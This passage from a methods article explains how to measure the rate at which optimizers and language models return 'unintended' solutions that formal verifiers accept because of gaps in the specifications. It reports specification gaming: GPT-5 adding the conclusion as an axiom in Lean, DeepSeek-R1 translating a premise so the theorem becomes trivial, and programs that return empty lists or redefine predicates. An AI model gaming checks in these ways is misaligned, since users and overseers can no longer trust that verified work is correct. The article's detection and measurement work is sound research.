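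To return an unintended solution on draw $j$, the search must see $j - 1$ rejections and then an unintended acceptance, which has probability $(1-p-q)^{j-1}q$. Adding this up over the $k$ draws gives

$$\Pr(\text{returns an unintended solution}) = \frac{q}{p+q}\left[1 - (1-p-q)^k\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the search returns anything at all. Dividing by it gives the share among returned solutions:

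$$\Pr(\text{unintended} \mid \text{something returned}) = \frac{q}{p+q}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.01$, the share is 2% at every $k$, but unintended@100 is 63%, because 100 draws will probably include an unintended solution even though an intended one nearly always comes first.

The share depends only on the ratio of $p$ to $q$, which both the model and the verifier affect. An intended program counts toward $p$ only if the verifier accepts it. If Dafny's solver fails to prove half of the intended programs correct but still verifies the simple, unintended ones, $p$ halves and the share rises, even though the model and the specification haven't changed.

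*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an equivalent formula that separates the two influences. If a fraction $r$ of answers is correct, and the verifier accepts correct answers with probability $T$ and wrong ones with probability $F$, then the proportion of accepted answers that are correct is $rT/(rT + (1-r)F)$. The paper uses the formula to show that checking each answer repeatedly can lower this proportion when the verdict varies from one check to the next, as it might with a language model as judge. In its example, 40% of answers are correct, and a single check accepts 90% of the correct answers and 47% of the wrong ones, so 56% of accepted answers are correct. But 60% of the wrong answers pass most of their checks, so taking the majority verdict over many checks raises $F$ to 0.6 and lowers the proportion correct to 50%.

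### Why the share still rises across mixed tasks

The earlier example of an easy and a hard task had only one model. Adding a stronger model shows that the two doses have opposite effects. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with $p = 0.5$ on easy tasks, $p = 0.001$ on hard ones, and $q = 0.01$ on both. The share is 2% on every easy task and 91% on every hard one.

With one draw per task, the verifier accepts a solution for 51% of the easy tasks and 1.1% of the hard ones. The overall share is

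$$\frac{0.01 + 0.01}{0.51 + 0.011} = 3.8\%.$$

With 100 draws, the search returns something for practically every easy task and for 67% of the hard ones. Multiplying each of these by its own share gives

$$\frac{1 \times 0.0196 + 0.669 \times 0.909}{1 + 0.669} = 37.6\%.$$

If a stronger model raises $p$ on the hard tasks from 0.001 to 0.02 and changes nothing else, the share on those tasks falls from 91% to 33%, and the overall share at 100 draws falls to 17.3%.

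| Draws per task | Share, weaker model | Share, stronger model | unintended@k, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10.4% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 37.6% | 17.3% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 46.4% | 17.6% | over 99.9% |

As the optimizer gets stronger, the share of unintended solutions rises down either column of shares but falls across each row. The two doses have opposite effects on the same tasks, specification and verifier, so the question of how the share depends on "strength" has no answer unless it specifies the dose. The last column shows no difference between the models because $q$ is the same for both.

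The improvement from the stronger model depends on the numbers chosen. The share on a task falls only if $p$ grows by a larger factor than $q$. If the stronger model also found the gap much more often, raising $q$ on the hard tasks from 0.01 to 0.3, the share on those tasks would be 94%, slightly higher than before.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that the share rises with more draws when tests are the verifier, and explains the rise using a similar model with easy and hard tasks. Each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. The paper fits this model to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, where 58% of tasks were easy for Llama. From these figures, the probability that a task is easy drops to 17% after one rejection and 3% after two, so a solution accepted on the third draw almost certainly belongs to a hard task. In terms of $p$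 and $q$, the figures imply that the share is 4% on easy tasks and 63% on hard ones, and that the overall share rises from 16% with one draw to 28% with unlimited draws.

A second version of the share averages $q/(p+q)$ over a fixed list of equally weighted tasks, which removes the effect of the changing mix. In the example above, this gives 46% for the weaker model and 18% for the stronger one at every $k$. If this average rises with the dose, the cause is not a change in which tasks the search solves. Differences in mix can also distort a comparison between two tools that solve different tasks.

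Some tasks in the fixed-list average have no accepted solutions and therefore no share. Leaving them out makes a weak model look better than it is, because they tend to be the hardest. Stroebl and colleagues instead compute bounds by assuming first that every solution to the missing tasks would have been correct, and then that every one would have been wrong. If the bounds are too far apart to support a conclusion, the experiment needs more samples on those tasks.

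### How many accepted solutions a comparison needs

Suppose the reference check finds no unintended solutions among 300 independent accepted ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual standard error of a proportion as $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$ for an observed rate $s$. Here that is zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. It is more useful to calculate the highest true rate that would still give no cases 5% of the time. Solving $(1-x)^{300} = 0.05$ gives $x = 1.0\%$, so the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 0.9%. For other sample sizes, this upper bound is roughly $3/n$.

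Comparing two doses takes much more data. Let the true shares be $s_1$ and $s_2$. To detect the difference with 80% probability (the power) in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm of the experiment needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[s_1(1-s_1) + s_2(1-s_2)]}{(s_1 - s_2)^2}$$

independent accepted solutions. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates calculations of this type. For shares of 2% and 4%, the formula gives about 1,140 per arm. If the verifier accepts only one candidate in ten, that means 11,400 candidates per arm.

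These solutions must be independent, but solutions to the same task are not. They are checked against the same specification, so if one exploits a gap in it, others probably do too. Intra-task correlation measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two solutions to the same task are no more alike than solutions to different tasks, and 1 if they always get the same label. With $m$ solutions per task and correlation $\rho$, the required number of solutions grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten solutions per task and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so each arm needs about 6,250 accepted solutions, from 625 tasks. The same correction applies to the experiment that found no cases. If its 300 solutions came from 30 tasks, they are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%.

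Few benchmarks are this large. With one accepted solution for each of HumanEval's 164 problems, an experiment has 80% power to detect a rise from 2% only if the rate reaches about 9%. Studies of that size will usually miss a doubling of a low rate, so when they find no trend, that is weak evidence that none exists.

Running both arms on the same tasks reduces the requirement, because some of the variation between tasks cancels out when the arms are compared task by task. Miller's formula for the number of tasks is

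$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}.$$

The first factor is the same 2.8 squared as before, and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two arms' true rates, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within a task, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of solutions per task. Extra solutions shrink only the last two terms. In the example with ten solutions per task, if the tasks' true rates in the two arms also have a correlation of 0.5, the requirement drops from 625 tasks to about 360. This assumes that both arms solve every task. Tasks that only one arm solves can't be paired, and dropping them limits the comparison to easier tasks.

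A benchmark may also contain similar tasks, such as the same problem in Dafny and in Lean, or several variants of one sorting task. An experimenter should treat each group of similar tasks as a single unit. Miller found that ignoring such groups understated the standard error by a factor of 3 on a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage.

### Drawing the dose-response curve

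A dose-response curve plots a rate against the dose. For the number of samples, one batch per task gives the whole curve:

1. Draw $n$ candidates for every task with each model, using the same settings throughout, where $n$ is at least twice the largest $k$ on the plot.
2. For each task $t$, record the number $a_t$ that the verifier accepts and the number $u_t$ of those that fail the reference check.
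3. At each $k$, compute the probability that the search returns something, $A_t(k) = 1 - \binom{n-a_t}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. The probability that it returns an unintended solution is $\frac{u_t}{a_t}A_t(k)$, or zero if $a_t = 0$.
4. Add up both quantities over all tasks and divide the second total by the first. This is the unintended share at $k$.
5. Draw one line per model, with $k$ on a logarithmic axis. Put the proportion of tasks solved and unintended@k in separate panels, so that readers can see whether the share moves because the set of solved tasks has changed.

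Stroebl and colleagues shuffled each batch 1,000 times and recorded the results at each $k$. The formula in the third step gives the average over every possible order without shuffling, because each accepted candidate is equally likely to come first.

The error bars should come from resampling tasks, not individual candidates. In a bootstrap, the experimenter draws a new list of the same length at random from the original tasks, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the models' candidates for each task drawn. Recomputing all the curves for a few thousand such lists shows how much the results depend on which tasks happened to be in the benchmark. Resampling individual candidates would treat ten solutions to one task as ten independent pieces of evidence, and would miss the largest source of variation, which is differences between tasks. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo,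 2026) studied curves of accuracy against the number of sampled answers, using a score to choose which answer to keep. At 64 samples, differences between questions accounted for about three quarters of the variance in whether the chosen answer was correct.

Whether the error bars should include variation between questions depends on the claim. Sarkar and Baichoo treat a benchmark as a fixed list of questions and ask how precisely an experiment measures the curve for that list, so they remove this variation. Miller treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. That approach better fits the claim that unintended solutions become more common with more search, because the claim is about tasks in general.

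Every $k$ uses the same batch, so the points on a curve are not independent, and a smooth rise over twenty values of $k$ does not confirm a trend twenty times. To test for a trend, one can compute the difference between the shares at two values of $k$ chosen in advance, say 1 and 100, in each bootstrap list, and check whether the middle 95% of those differences excludes zero. The same method can test the difference between two models at the same $k$, and using the same tasks for both models in each list preserves the benefit of pairing.

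If someone instead picks the most striking $k$ after looking at the plot, ordinary error bars are too narrow, since each covers only its own point. Sarkar and Baichoo recommend a simultaneous band, which contains the entire curve with 95% probability. Such bands can require many more answers. For 100 questions and 64 values of $k$, a single run of 6,400 answers is enough to estimate the whole curve, but a band of about ±3 points took 192,000 answers with a standard method and 79,133 with theirs.

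## Labelling by rules fixed before the search

Every rate on a dose-response curve depends on how many accepted solutions fail the requirement. If a person decides which ones fail after reading them, their standard can change from one solution to the next. An odd program from a long search may look more suspicious than a plain one from a single draw, even if both return the same outputs. A rule written before the search treats both programs the same way, and a script can apply it to thousands of solutions.

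Six kinds of rule are available. Some examine the solution, while others examine only the specification or the statement the optimizer submitted. The table applies them to the sorting task in which the specification requires only ascending order, so the verifier accepts a program that always returns the empty list.

| Rule | What it examines | Result for the empty-list program |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reference check | the solution | unintended, because [3, 1, 2] loses its elements |
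| Vacuity test | the specification | no fault, because the clause does exclude [2, 1] |
| Two programs with different outputs | the specification | more than one output allowed |
| Known wrong outputs | the specification | fault, if any of the wrong outputs is in ascending order |
| Statement proved against statement set | the submission | no fault, because the statement is unchanged |
| Task with no faithful solution | the task | no result until the experimenter changes the task |

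### The hidden reference check

The reference check for sorting is the full specification, including the permutation clause, which the optimizer has no access to. The experimenter can also use this reference before the search. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the visible precondition and postcondition, and $P_0$ and $Q_0$ those of the reference. If $P_0 \Rightarrow P$ and $Q \Rightarrow Q_0$ both hold, any program that satisfies the visible specification also satisfies the reference, so the task has no gap to exploit. The experimenter can then leave the task out or keep it as a control.

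*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) wrote these implications and the reverse ones, $P \Rightarrow P_0$ and $Q_0 \Rightarrow Q$, as proof obligations for the verifier Verus. It applied them to specifications written by language models in 13,716 files covering 762 tasks. Among the accepted files that this comparison flagged, 84.1% had a failed proof in the reverse direction. Such a failure suggests that the model's specification demands more than the reference does, which can reject correct programs but does not accept wrong ones. A rule for unintended solutions should therefore use only the forward implications.

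A failed proof, like any rejection by a verifier, is also weak evidence, and Wang and colleagues stress that it does not confirm a difference. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks like CLEVER, where a failure can come from the specification, the program or the limits of the prover. Such failures could distort a dose-response curve if the rule labels a solution unintended whenever Dafny cannot prove it against the reference. If a stronger optimizer writes longer programs, which are harder to prove, the measured share of unintended solutions will rise even if every program sorts correctly.

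The experimenter can avoid this problem by using three labels. A solution is intended if the verifier proves it correct against the reference, unintended if it gives a wrong output on some valid input, and unresolved otherwise. The experimenter can then compute the share of unintended solutions twice, counting the unresolved ones first as intended and then as unintended, and report both figures.

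Hidden tests are an easier way to check files against the reference, and a failed test provides a concrete input that shows the failure. But passing the tests doesn't establish that a file is equivalent to the reference. In the study by Wang and colleagues, tests rejected 23.6% of the accepted files, and only 63.2% of the files that passed were proved equivalent. The other 36.8% include both files with real differences that the tests missed and equivalent files for which Verus failed to find a proof.

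The rule also has to state what counts as failing. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) had an agent write verified Dafny programs for competitive programming problems, then compiled them to Python and ran the original tests. On the easy and medium problems, 127 programs verified, but 89 of those failed the tests. All 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The unintended share is therefore 70% if the requirement includes the competition's resource limits, but there is no sign of any unintended solution if it covers only the output. Either choice is defensible, but an experimenter who makes it after seeing the results could pick whichever gives the preferred figure.

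The reference itself may be wrong. Wang and colleagues selected 61 of their 762 reference specifications for review and labelled 36 as probably defective. They repaired one by restoring a missing guarantee, and 10 of the 11 files that had failed against it were equivalent to the repaired version. An experimenter who finds such an error during an experiment should correct the reference and relabel the solutions at every dose, not only the ones that revealed it.

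*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* gives a reason to be cautious about having a model write the reference instead of expensive experts. It found that model-written formal specifications were worse than HoarePrompt, a method that uses no formal specification, at predicting whether code met its requirement.

### Vacuous specifications and missing postconditions

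A specification is vacuous if every program satisfies it. This happens when no input meets the precondition $P$ or when every output meets the postcondition $Q$. Wang and colleagues test for both cases by trying to prove in Verus that $P$ is equivalent to false or that $Q$ is equivalent to true. The test needs no reference, and a successful proof establishes that the specification is vacuous.

Most gaps are only partial. Suppose the sorting specification has both of its clauses but also the precondition `requires |a| <= 1`, which limits it to lists with at most one element. A program that returns its input unchanged then verifies. The vacuity test doesn't detect the fault, because one-element lists satisfy the precondition. Checking the precondition against a list of inputs that the program must handle does detect it, because the precondition wrongly excludes inputs such as [3, 1, 2].

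In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an extreme specification as a control. It accepted every correct output in the test set and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition accepted none of the required inputs. A score based only on outputs would have been perfect. The control shows that such a specification is possible, but it doesn't measure how often models write one.

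A related check tests whether the proof has anything to do with the specification. Vempaty and colleagues' version, the ensures-binding gate, requires at least one `ensures` clause to name a predicate or function defined in the accompanying specification file. It takes less than 10 milliseconds because it checks only the program's syntax. This gate produced the 1.9% figure for the reproduced HumanEval pipeline, where Dafny had accepted 99.1% of the samples. On two other sets of Python problems, 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted samples passed.

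These low figures are partly due to the prompt. The pipeline's worked example contained a method with no postcondition and test expectations that Dafny assumes instead of proving, and the model wrote programs of the same form. Even so, 1,519 of the 1,640 HumanEval samples passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, and 1,270 passed a stricter set.

Vempaty and colleagues state that the gate is syntactic and that a missing reference does not prove a specification vacuous. A sorting method whose `ensures` clauses spell out ascending order and permutation directly would fail the gate because it names no predicate, even though its specification is complete. `ensures isSorted(out)` would pass, as would a clause naming a predicate that is always true.

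Their own pipeline enforces the gate, yet 11.48% and 14.82% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on two Rust benchmarks. As a share of all attempts, the same failures come to 5.96% and 3.33%, which reverses the order of the two benchmarks. A tie to the specification is therefore a reasonable condition for counting a program as verified, but it can't replace the reference check.

### Two programs with different outputs

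If a specification leaves a gap, two programs may both satisfy it and still give different outputs for the same input. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test whose result anyone can recheck. Let $A_S(x)$ be the set of outputs that specification $S$ allows on input $x$. The paper calls $S$ strong if at least one input is valid and $A_S(x)$ has exactly one member for every valid $x$, and weak if $A_S(x)$ has more than one member for some valid $x$.

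To certify that a specification is strong, DafnyCert writes a small method that calls the original program twice on the same input and asserts that the two results are equal. Dafny verifies a call using only the called method's specification, not its code, so it can prove the assertion only if the specification allows only one output for that input.

If that proof fails, DafnyCert looks for evidence of weakness:

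1. It makes small changes to the original program, or replaces the whole body with default values.
2. It keeps the changed versions that Dafny still verifies against the same specification.
3. It runs them and the original on up to 200 valid inputs.
4. If two outputs differ, it saves the changed program and the input as a certificate.

The default-value program returns the empty list, which satisfies the ascending-order specification. On [3, 1, 2] the original program returns [1, 2, 3], so the specification is weak. Adding the permutation clause makes the specification strong, because a given collection of integers has only one ascending arrangement.

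This trick of returning a default value often works. In a sample of 491 methods, 431 had weak specifications, and replacing the body with default values was enough to certify 68.7% of them. A weak optimizer could find gaps like these.

A weak specification can still be correct. If the task is to sort people by age and two of them are 30, either order is acceptable, and a specification that allows both is weak by this definition even though it matches the requirement exactly. Silva and colleagues therefore distinguish an intrinsic label, which depends only on the specification, from an extrinsic one, which compares the specification with the intended behavior. A certificate of weakness proves that the specification has a gap only if the task allows exactly one output for each input.

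A strong specification can also be wrong. One that asks for a permutation in descending order allows exactly one output for each list of integers, but the user may have wanted ascending order. Silva and colleagues found such a specification in Dafny-Synthesis, a benchmark whose specifications people had labelled by hand. It allowed only one output, which differed from the one in the task description.

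They certified all 3,910 methods in their dataset, 91.3% of them automatically, and found 587 strong specifications and 3,323 weak ones. The benchmarks' own labels disagreed with the certified ones in 16.3% of cases. Some of the disagreement reflects the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic labels, and some comes from labelling whole files instead of single methods. But in 19 of the 20 disagreements in Dafny-Synthesis, people had labelled a specification strong when it had a certificate of weakness.

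A certificate of weakness labels the specification but does not identify which accepted programs are unintended. The original program in the certificate may be good. To label a solution, the experimenter can compare its outputs with those of a trusted program if each input has only one correct output. If several outputs are correct, this comparison would label good solutions as unintended. Agarwal and colleagues describe test cases that avoid this problem by pairing each input with the set of all its correct outputs.

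### Known wrong outputs

Another way to test a specification is to check whether it rejects wrong answers. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to Verus specifications for 1,006 competitive programming problems in Rust. A postcondition is a logical formula that does not normally run, so the paper's tool, Post2Exe, translates it into a program. The program receives a valid input with a wrong output and should reject the pair.

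To produce the wrong outputs, a language model writes five plausible but flawed solutions to each problem, and another tool makes small changes to the correct code. If these programs don't produce enough distinct wrong outputs, the pipeline alters the correct outputs directly. The target is ten wrong outputs for each correct one.

Post2Exe could translate 85% of the postconditions, and Xie and colleagues reviewed the rest by hand. The check found 60 postconditions that accepted a wrong output, although human experts had reviewed the specifications during construction. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or −1 for both if it is absent. The specification did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted the answer [−9, −8].

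(The terminology here is confusing. Xie and colleagues call a specification complete if it admits no wrong solution. Wang and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues call that property soundness, and use "complete" for a specification that excludes no right answer.)

This check can find a gap in the specification only if the test set includes a wrong output that the specification accepts. Suppose someone tries to repair the sorting specification by requiring that the output be ascending, have the same length as the input and contain only values from the input. For the input [3, 1, 2], the new specification correctly rejects [3, 1, 2], [2, 3] and [1, 2, 4], but it accepts [1, 1, 1]. Unless the test set includes an output like this, the specification passes the check. A strong optimizer may find such an output even if the people who wrote the test set did not.

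When a task has several correct answers, an altered output may also be correct. The experimenter therefore has to confirm that each altered output is wrong before using it as evidence against a specification.

The check examines the specification, so its result can differ from that of the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues applied a four-part check, which includes Post2Exe and a comparison of preconditions, to the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests on the second Rust benchmark. Of these, 535 passed and 781 failed at least one part. Since all 781 had behaved correctly on every hidden test, counting them all as unintended solutions would confuse programs that do the wrong thing with programs whose specifications might have allowed it.

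### The statement proved and the statement set

An optimizer that can edit the specification may prove something easier than what the experimenter asked for. If the specification requires the output to be sorted and to be a permutation of the input, the optimizer could delete the permutation clause or redefine `isPermutation` to be always true. Comparing the submitted statement with the original catches this without any judgment about what the program should do.

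Breen and colleagues extract the `requires` and `ensures` clauses from both files and check that all the original clauses remain. A separate filter rejects constructs that bypass the proof, such as `assume`. The clause comparison would miss the redefined predicate, because the clause that names it stays the same, so a language model checks for such tricks afterward. Checking only that the original clauses remain would also allow a new `requires` clause, which narrows the inputs that the program must handle. The benchmark's own acceptance rule is stricter and forbids any change to the supplied specification, definitions or functions.

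Silva and colleagues' validator avoids both loopholes. Certificate authors can write only inside marked regions, and the validator empties those regions and checks that everything else matches the original byte for byte. An experiment on optimizer strength can use the same method when the specification is fixed. The optimizer gets marked regions for its program, its proof and any helper lemmas, and the harness rejects any submission that differs from the original outside them.

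Checking that the statement is unchanged shows only that the optimizer solved the problem as written. The empty-list program always passes this check because it leaves the ascending-order specification unchanged.

### Tasks on which no faithful solution can pass

The experimenter can also design a task so that any accepted solution must be unintended, which removes the need to inspect solutions. For example, the specification could require ascending order and also require that a non-empty list keep its first element first. A correct sort fails verification because it turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. But a program that repeats the first element, returning [3, 3, 3], meets both requirements. *ImpossibleBench* uses the same idea with tests that contradict the task description.

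The unintended share is always 100% here, so the useful figures are the unintended rate per sample and unintended@k. They measure how often the optimizer exploits a gap when no intended solution exists, which may be quite different from how often it does so when one is available.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) applied this idea to a formal verifier. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English. The model had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then prove the theorem or its negation. Lean checks the proof but cannot check whether the axioms match the English. In one set of runs, the models received each problem twice, once with instructions to prove the conclusion and once to prove its negation, and they could report failure instead. If the premises are consistent,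 a faithful translation can succeed in at most one direction.

The models mostly did not force a proof. When told which direction to prove, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the problems and the prompt. On the 203 problems from the FOLIO dataset, each model proved both directions for 7 to 11 problems under each prompt. Errors in the dataset explained much of this. Seven problems had contradictory premises, such as one that put James in the lab and another that said he did not work there, and an eighth had a wrong answer key. With these eight removed, between 0 and 4 problems remained.

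Kim and colleagues also examined 124 proofs that reached a wrong definite answer, and a language model judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. Hinting that a literal translation might not be enough seemed to make a difference: 17 of 49 errors involved an unfaithful translation with the hint, compared with 12 of 75 without it. They conclude that there was no evidence of systematic gaming when one model wrote both the translation and the proof in a single pass, but allow that their signals may have missed some. For instance, a translation that is wrong in only one direction does not produce two contradictory proofs.

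### Added axioms in a two-stage pipeline

In another version of the experiment, Kim and colleagues separated translation from proof. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. It then received this text and the original English, and had to supply the proof without changing anything else. A script compared the text before and after this step.

GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in one. After setting aside two runs on faulty problems, the judge classified 59 of GPT-5's 105 remaining additions as simply the conclusion to be proved. Others were common knowledge missing from the premises, invented claims, or statements that contradicted the existing axioms and so made anything provable.

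DeepSeek-R1 instead made its errors in the translation. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof requires a further rule connecting Tokyo with those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the last summer Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. In its reasoning, it wrote that this reading "would make the theorem trivial." GPT-5 translated the premise correctly but could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom.

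Comparing statements catches GPT-5's addition but not DeepSeek-R1's translation, because DeepSeek-R1 changed nothing between the stages. If the harness had rejected every altered statement, GPT-5's 107 additions would have disappeared from the accepted solutions and DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations would have remained. Comparing the two models by this rule alone would therefore be misleading. The design may also have encouraged the additions, since a model that found a bad translation while working on the proof was not allowed to go back and correct it.

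GPT-5 made more proof attempts in runs where it added an axiom. Of the 88 problems on which it added an axiom at least once, 73 also had runs in which it did not. On those 73, runs with an added axiom averaged 2.06 attempts and runs without one averaged 1.31. More search may produce more unintended solutions, but this correlation does not establish that.

The data cannot support that reading, because nobody assigned the number of attempts. The model got another attempt, up to three, only if the previous one had failed to compile, so runs with more attempts were those in which the proof was going badly. Comparing runs on the same problem does not remove this difference, since the model produced a new translation in each run. Kim and colleagues found that the same English sentence could become a claim about everyone in one run and about someone in another, which changed what was provable. An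 unprovable translation could cause both the extra attempts and the added axiom.

Repeated failure may still have made GPT-5 more likely to add axioms. Testing this would require giving the model the same translation many times and randomly setting the limit at one, two or three attempts each time. If the model added axioms more often under the higher limits, the extra attempts would be the cause.

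### A definition that does not mention intent

Kim and colleagues define gaming by its outcome. An unfaithful translation counts as gaming if its errors let a proof compile that would not have compiled with a faithful translation. A mistranslation that stops the proof from compiling counts as an ordinary mistake. The definition does not depend on whether the model meant to cheat, which would be hard to establish even with access to its reasoning.

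Rules fixed before the search suit experiments on optimizer strength because they work for any optimizer. An enumerator that tries short programs first will return the empty list without detecting that a clause is missing. A language model may return it after noticing the missing clause, or because it misread the task. All of these programs fail the user in the same way, but a definition based on intent would label them differently.

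The definition is hard to apply because it depends on what a faithful translation would have achieved. If the correct answer to a logic problem is that the conclusion can be neither proved nor refuted, no faithful translation can prove it, so any proof that compiles is gaming. If the correct answer is that the conclusion is true, a faithful translation might also have compiled, and the errors may not have been needed. Labelling every solution that fails the requirement as unintended avoids this question, but it also counts errors that gave the optimizer no advantage.

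The rule should also specify which output it labels. In the medals problem, GPT-5's proof compiled with the added axiom, but its final answer was "Uncertain", and it acknowledged that the axiom was not legitimate. A system that uses whatever Lean accepts would have taken the proof as valid, but a person reading the answer would not have been misled.

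## Labelling by judgment without hindsight

Rules fixed before the search leave some accepted solutions unlabelled. The requirement may be ambiguous, as in 13 of the CLEVER entries, or the task may have no reference specification. A person then has to judge whether the solution does what the user wanted, usually after seeing it, which can change the judgment.

### What knowing the outcome does to a judgment

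Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. The classic evidence comes from three 1975 experiments, republished in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

In the first experiment, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups each read an added sentence reporting a different outcome as the true one, so three of them received a false report. Students who read only the account gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among students who had read that the British won. For all 24 reported outcomes across six versions of the experiment, the average estimate was higher among students who had read the report, by 10.8 percentage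 points on average. Reports multiplied an outcome's odds by a larger factor when the outcome had seemed less likely to students without a report.

Reading about the outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. On a seven-point relevance scale, students who had read that the British won rated this fact 5.78, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11.

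In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates still shifted by 9.2 points, not significantly less than in the first experiment. In the third, students had to guess the answers of other students who had not been told the outcome, and the shift was 8.7 points.

A reviewer deciding what a specification's author meant before anyone had seen the solution is doing something close to guessing what uninformed people thought. Fischhoff's students estimated the probabilities of events rather than interpreting requirements, so the size of the effect may differ. But asking people to ignore what they knew barely helped, which is a good reason to hide information from reviewers instead of telling them to disregard it.

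### How a reviewer can create or hide a trend

In the earlier task of sorting people by age, suppose nobody has decided whether people of the same age must stay in their original order. An insertion sort usually keeps them in that order, so the question doesn't come up. Then a longer search finds a program that reverses them. A reviewer who has just seen it swap two 30-year-olds may feel that the request obviously ruled this out, although the same reviewer might have accepted either order a week earlier.

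Unusual solutions raise such questions more often than plain ones, and a stronger optimizer may find more of them. Suppose 5% of accepted solutions violate the requirement at both a low and a high dose. Unusual but acceptable solutions are another 2% at the low dose and 20% at the high dose. If hindsight leads reviewers to label a quarter of these acceptable solutions as violations, the measured violation rate rises from 5.5% at the low dose to 10% at the high dose, even though the true rate is 5% at both.

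Reviewers can also make the opposite error and accept a solution because the verifier did. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, suggest how much a lenient reviewer can miss. They had two systems, Herald and Kimina, translate competition problems from English into Lean, with up to 128 attempts per problem. An automated judge translated the Lean back into English and used a language model to compare the result with the original. The judge credited Herald with correctly translating 97.5% of the test problems and Kimina 98.4%. Human reviewers put the figures at 62.7% and 90.6%, a difference of about 28 points between the systems, compared with less than one point under the automated judge.

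### A review procedure

The review starts before the search, with a plain-language statement of the requirement and a list of rulings on borderline cases. For a sorting task, these would cover ties, duplicates, the empty list and time limits. The rulings should come from the requirement and not from the formal specification, which may contain the mistake. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) recommends a "challenge file" that states a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof, so that everyone works toward the same target. Rute also warns that the target may misstate the problem. In the same discussion, the mathematician Boris Alexeev called such misstatements the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

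Reviewers should first see only what a program does. A script runs each accepted program on inputs chosen before the search and shows the reviewer each input with its output, such as [3, 1, 2] with the empty list. The reviewer records a label, then reads the code and records a second one. Reading the code is necessary because a program that stores the right answers for the chosen inputs would pass the first review. Keeping both labels shows how often reading the code changed a reviewer's mind, and in which direction. A mathematical proof has no outputs to inspect, but reviewers can compare the formal statement with the requirement before they learn whether or how the optimizer proved it.

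The reviewers should not know which optimizer produced a solution or how long it searched. The experimenter can shuffle solutions from all doses, remove comments, and standardize the formatting and variable names, since a model's style might identify it. Length is harder to disguise, so if longer searches return longer programs, reviewers may still guess the dose. This is another reason to collect the first label from behavior alone.

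Each batch should also contain solutions whose correct labels the experimenter already knows. Some of the good ones should look strange, like the sorting program that counts how often each integer occurs, and some of the bad ones should look ordinary. The experimenter can then measure how often reviewers reject good solutions and pass bad ones. If reviewers pass about 95% of good solutions, estimating that rate to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 200 known good solutions.

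Two people should label every solution independently. Their raw rate of agreement can look impressive when unintended solutions are rare. Two reviewers who each called a random 10% of solutions unintended would agree on 82% of them, mostly by both saying "intended". Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

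If these reviewers actually agree on 92% of solutions, kappa is $(0.92 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.56$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A third person can settle the disagreements, but the experimenter should calculate kappa from the original labels. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two reviewers who have seen the same loophole can have the same hindsight bias.

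Finally, reviewers need an "undetermined" label for cases that the requirement and the rulings do not settle. Without it, they have to invent a ruling after seeing the solution. The experimenter can then report the unintended share as a range, as with solutions that a reference check leaves unresolved. If the range is wide, the requirement was too vague for the experiment.

### Erdős Problem 124

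A mathematical proof from late 2025 shows how hard it can be to label a solution when nobody fixed the requirement beforehand. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked a question about sums of powers. Take several different whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_r$, each at least 3, for which

$$\frac{1}{d_1 - 1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r - 1} \ge 1.$$

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because $\frac12 + \frac13 + \frac16 = 1$. Is every sufficiently large integer a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once?

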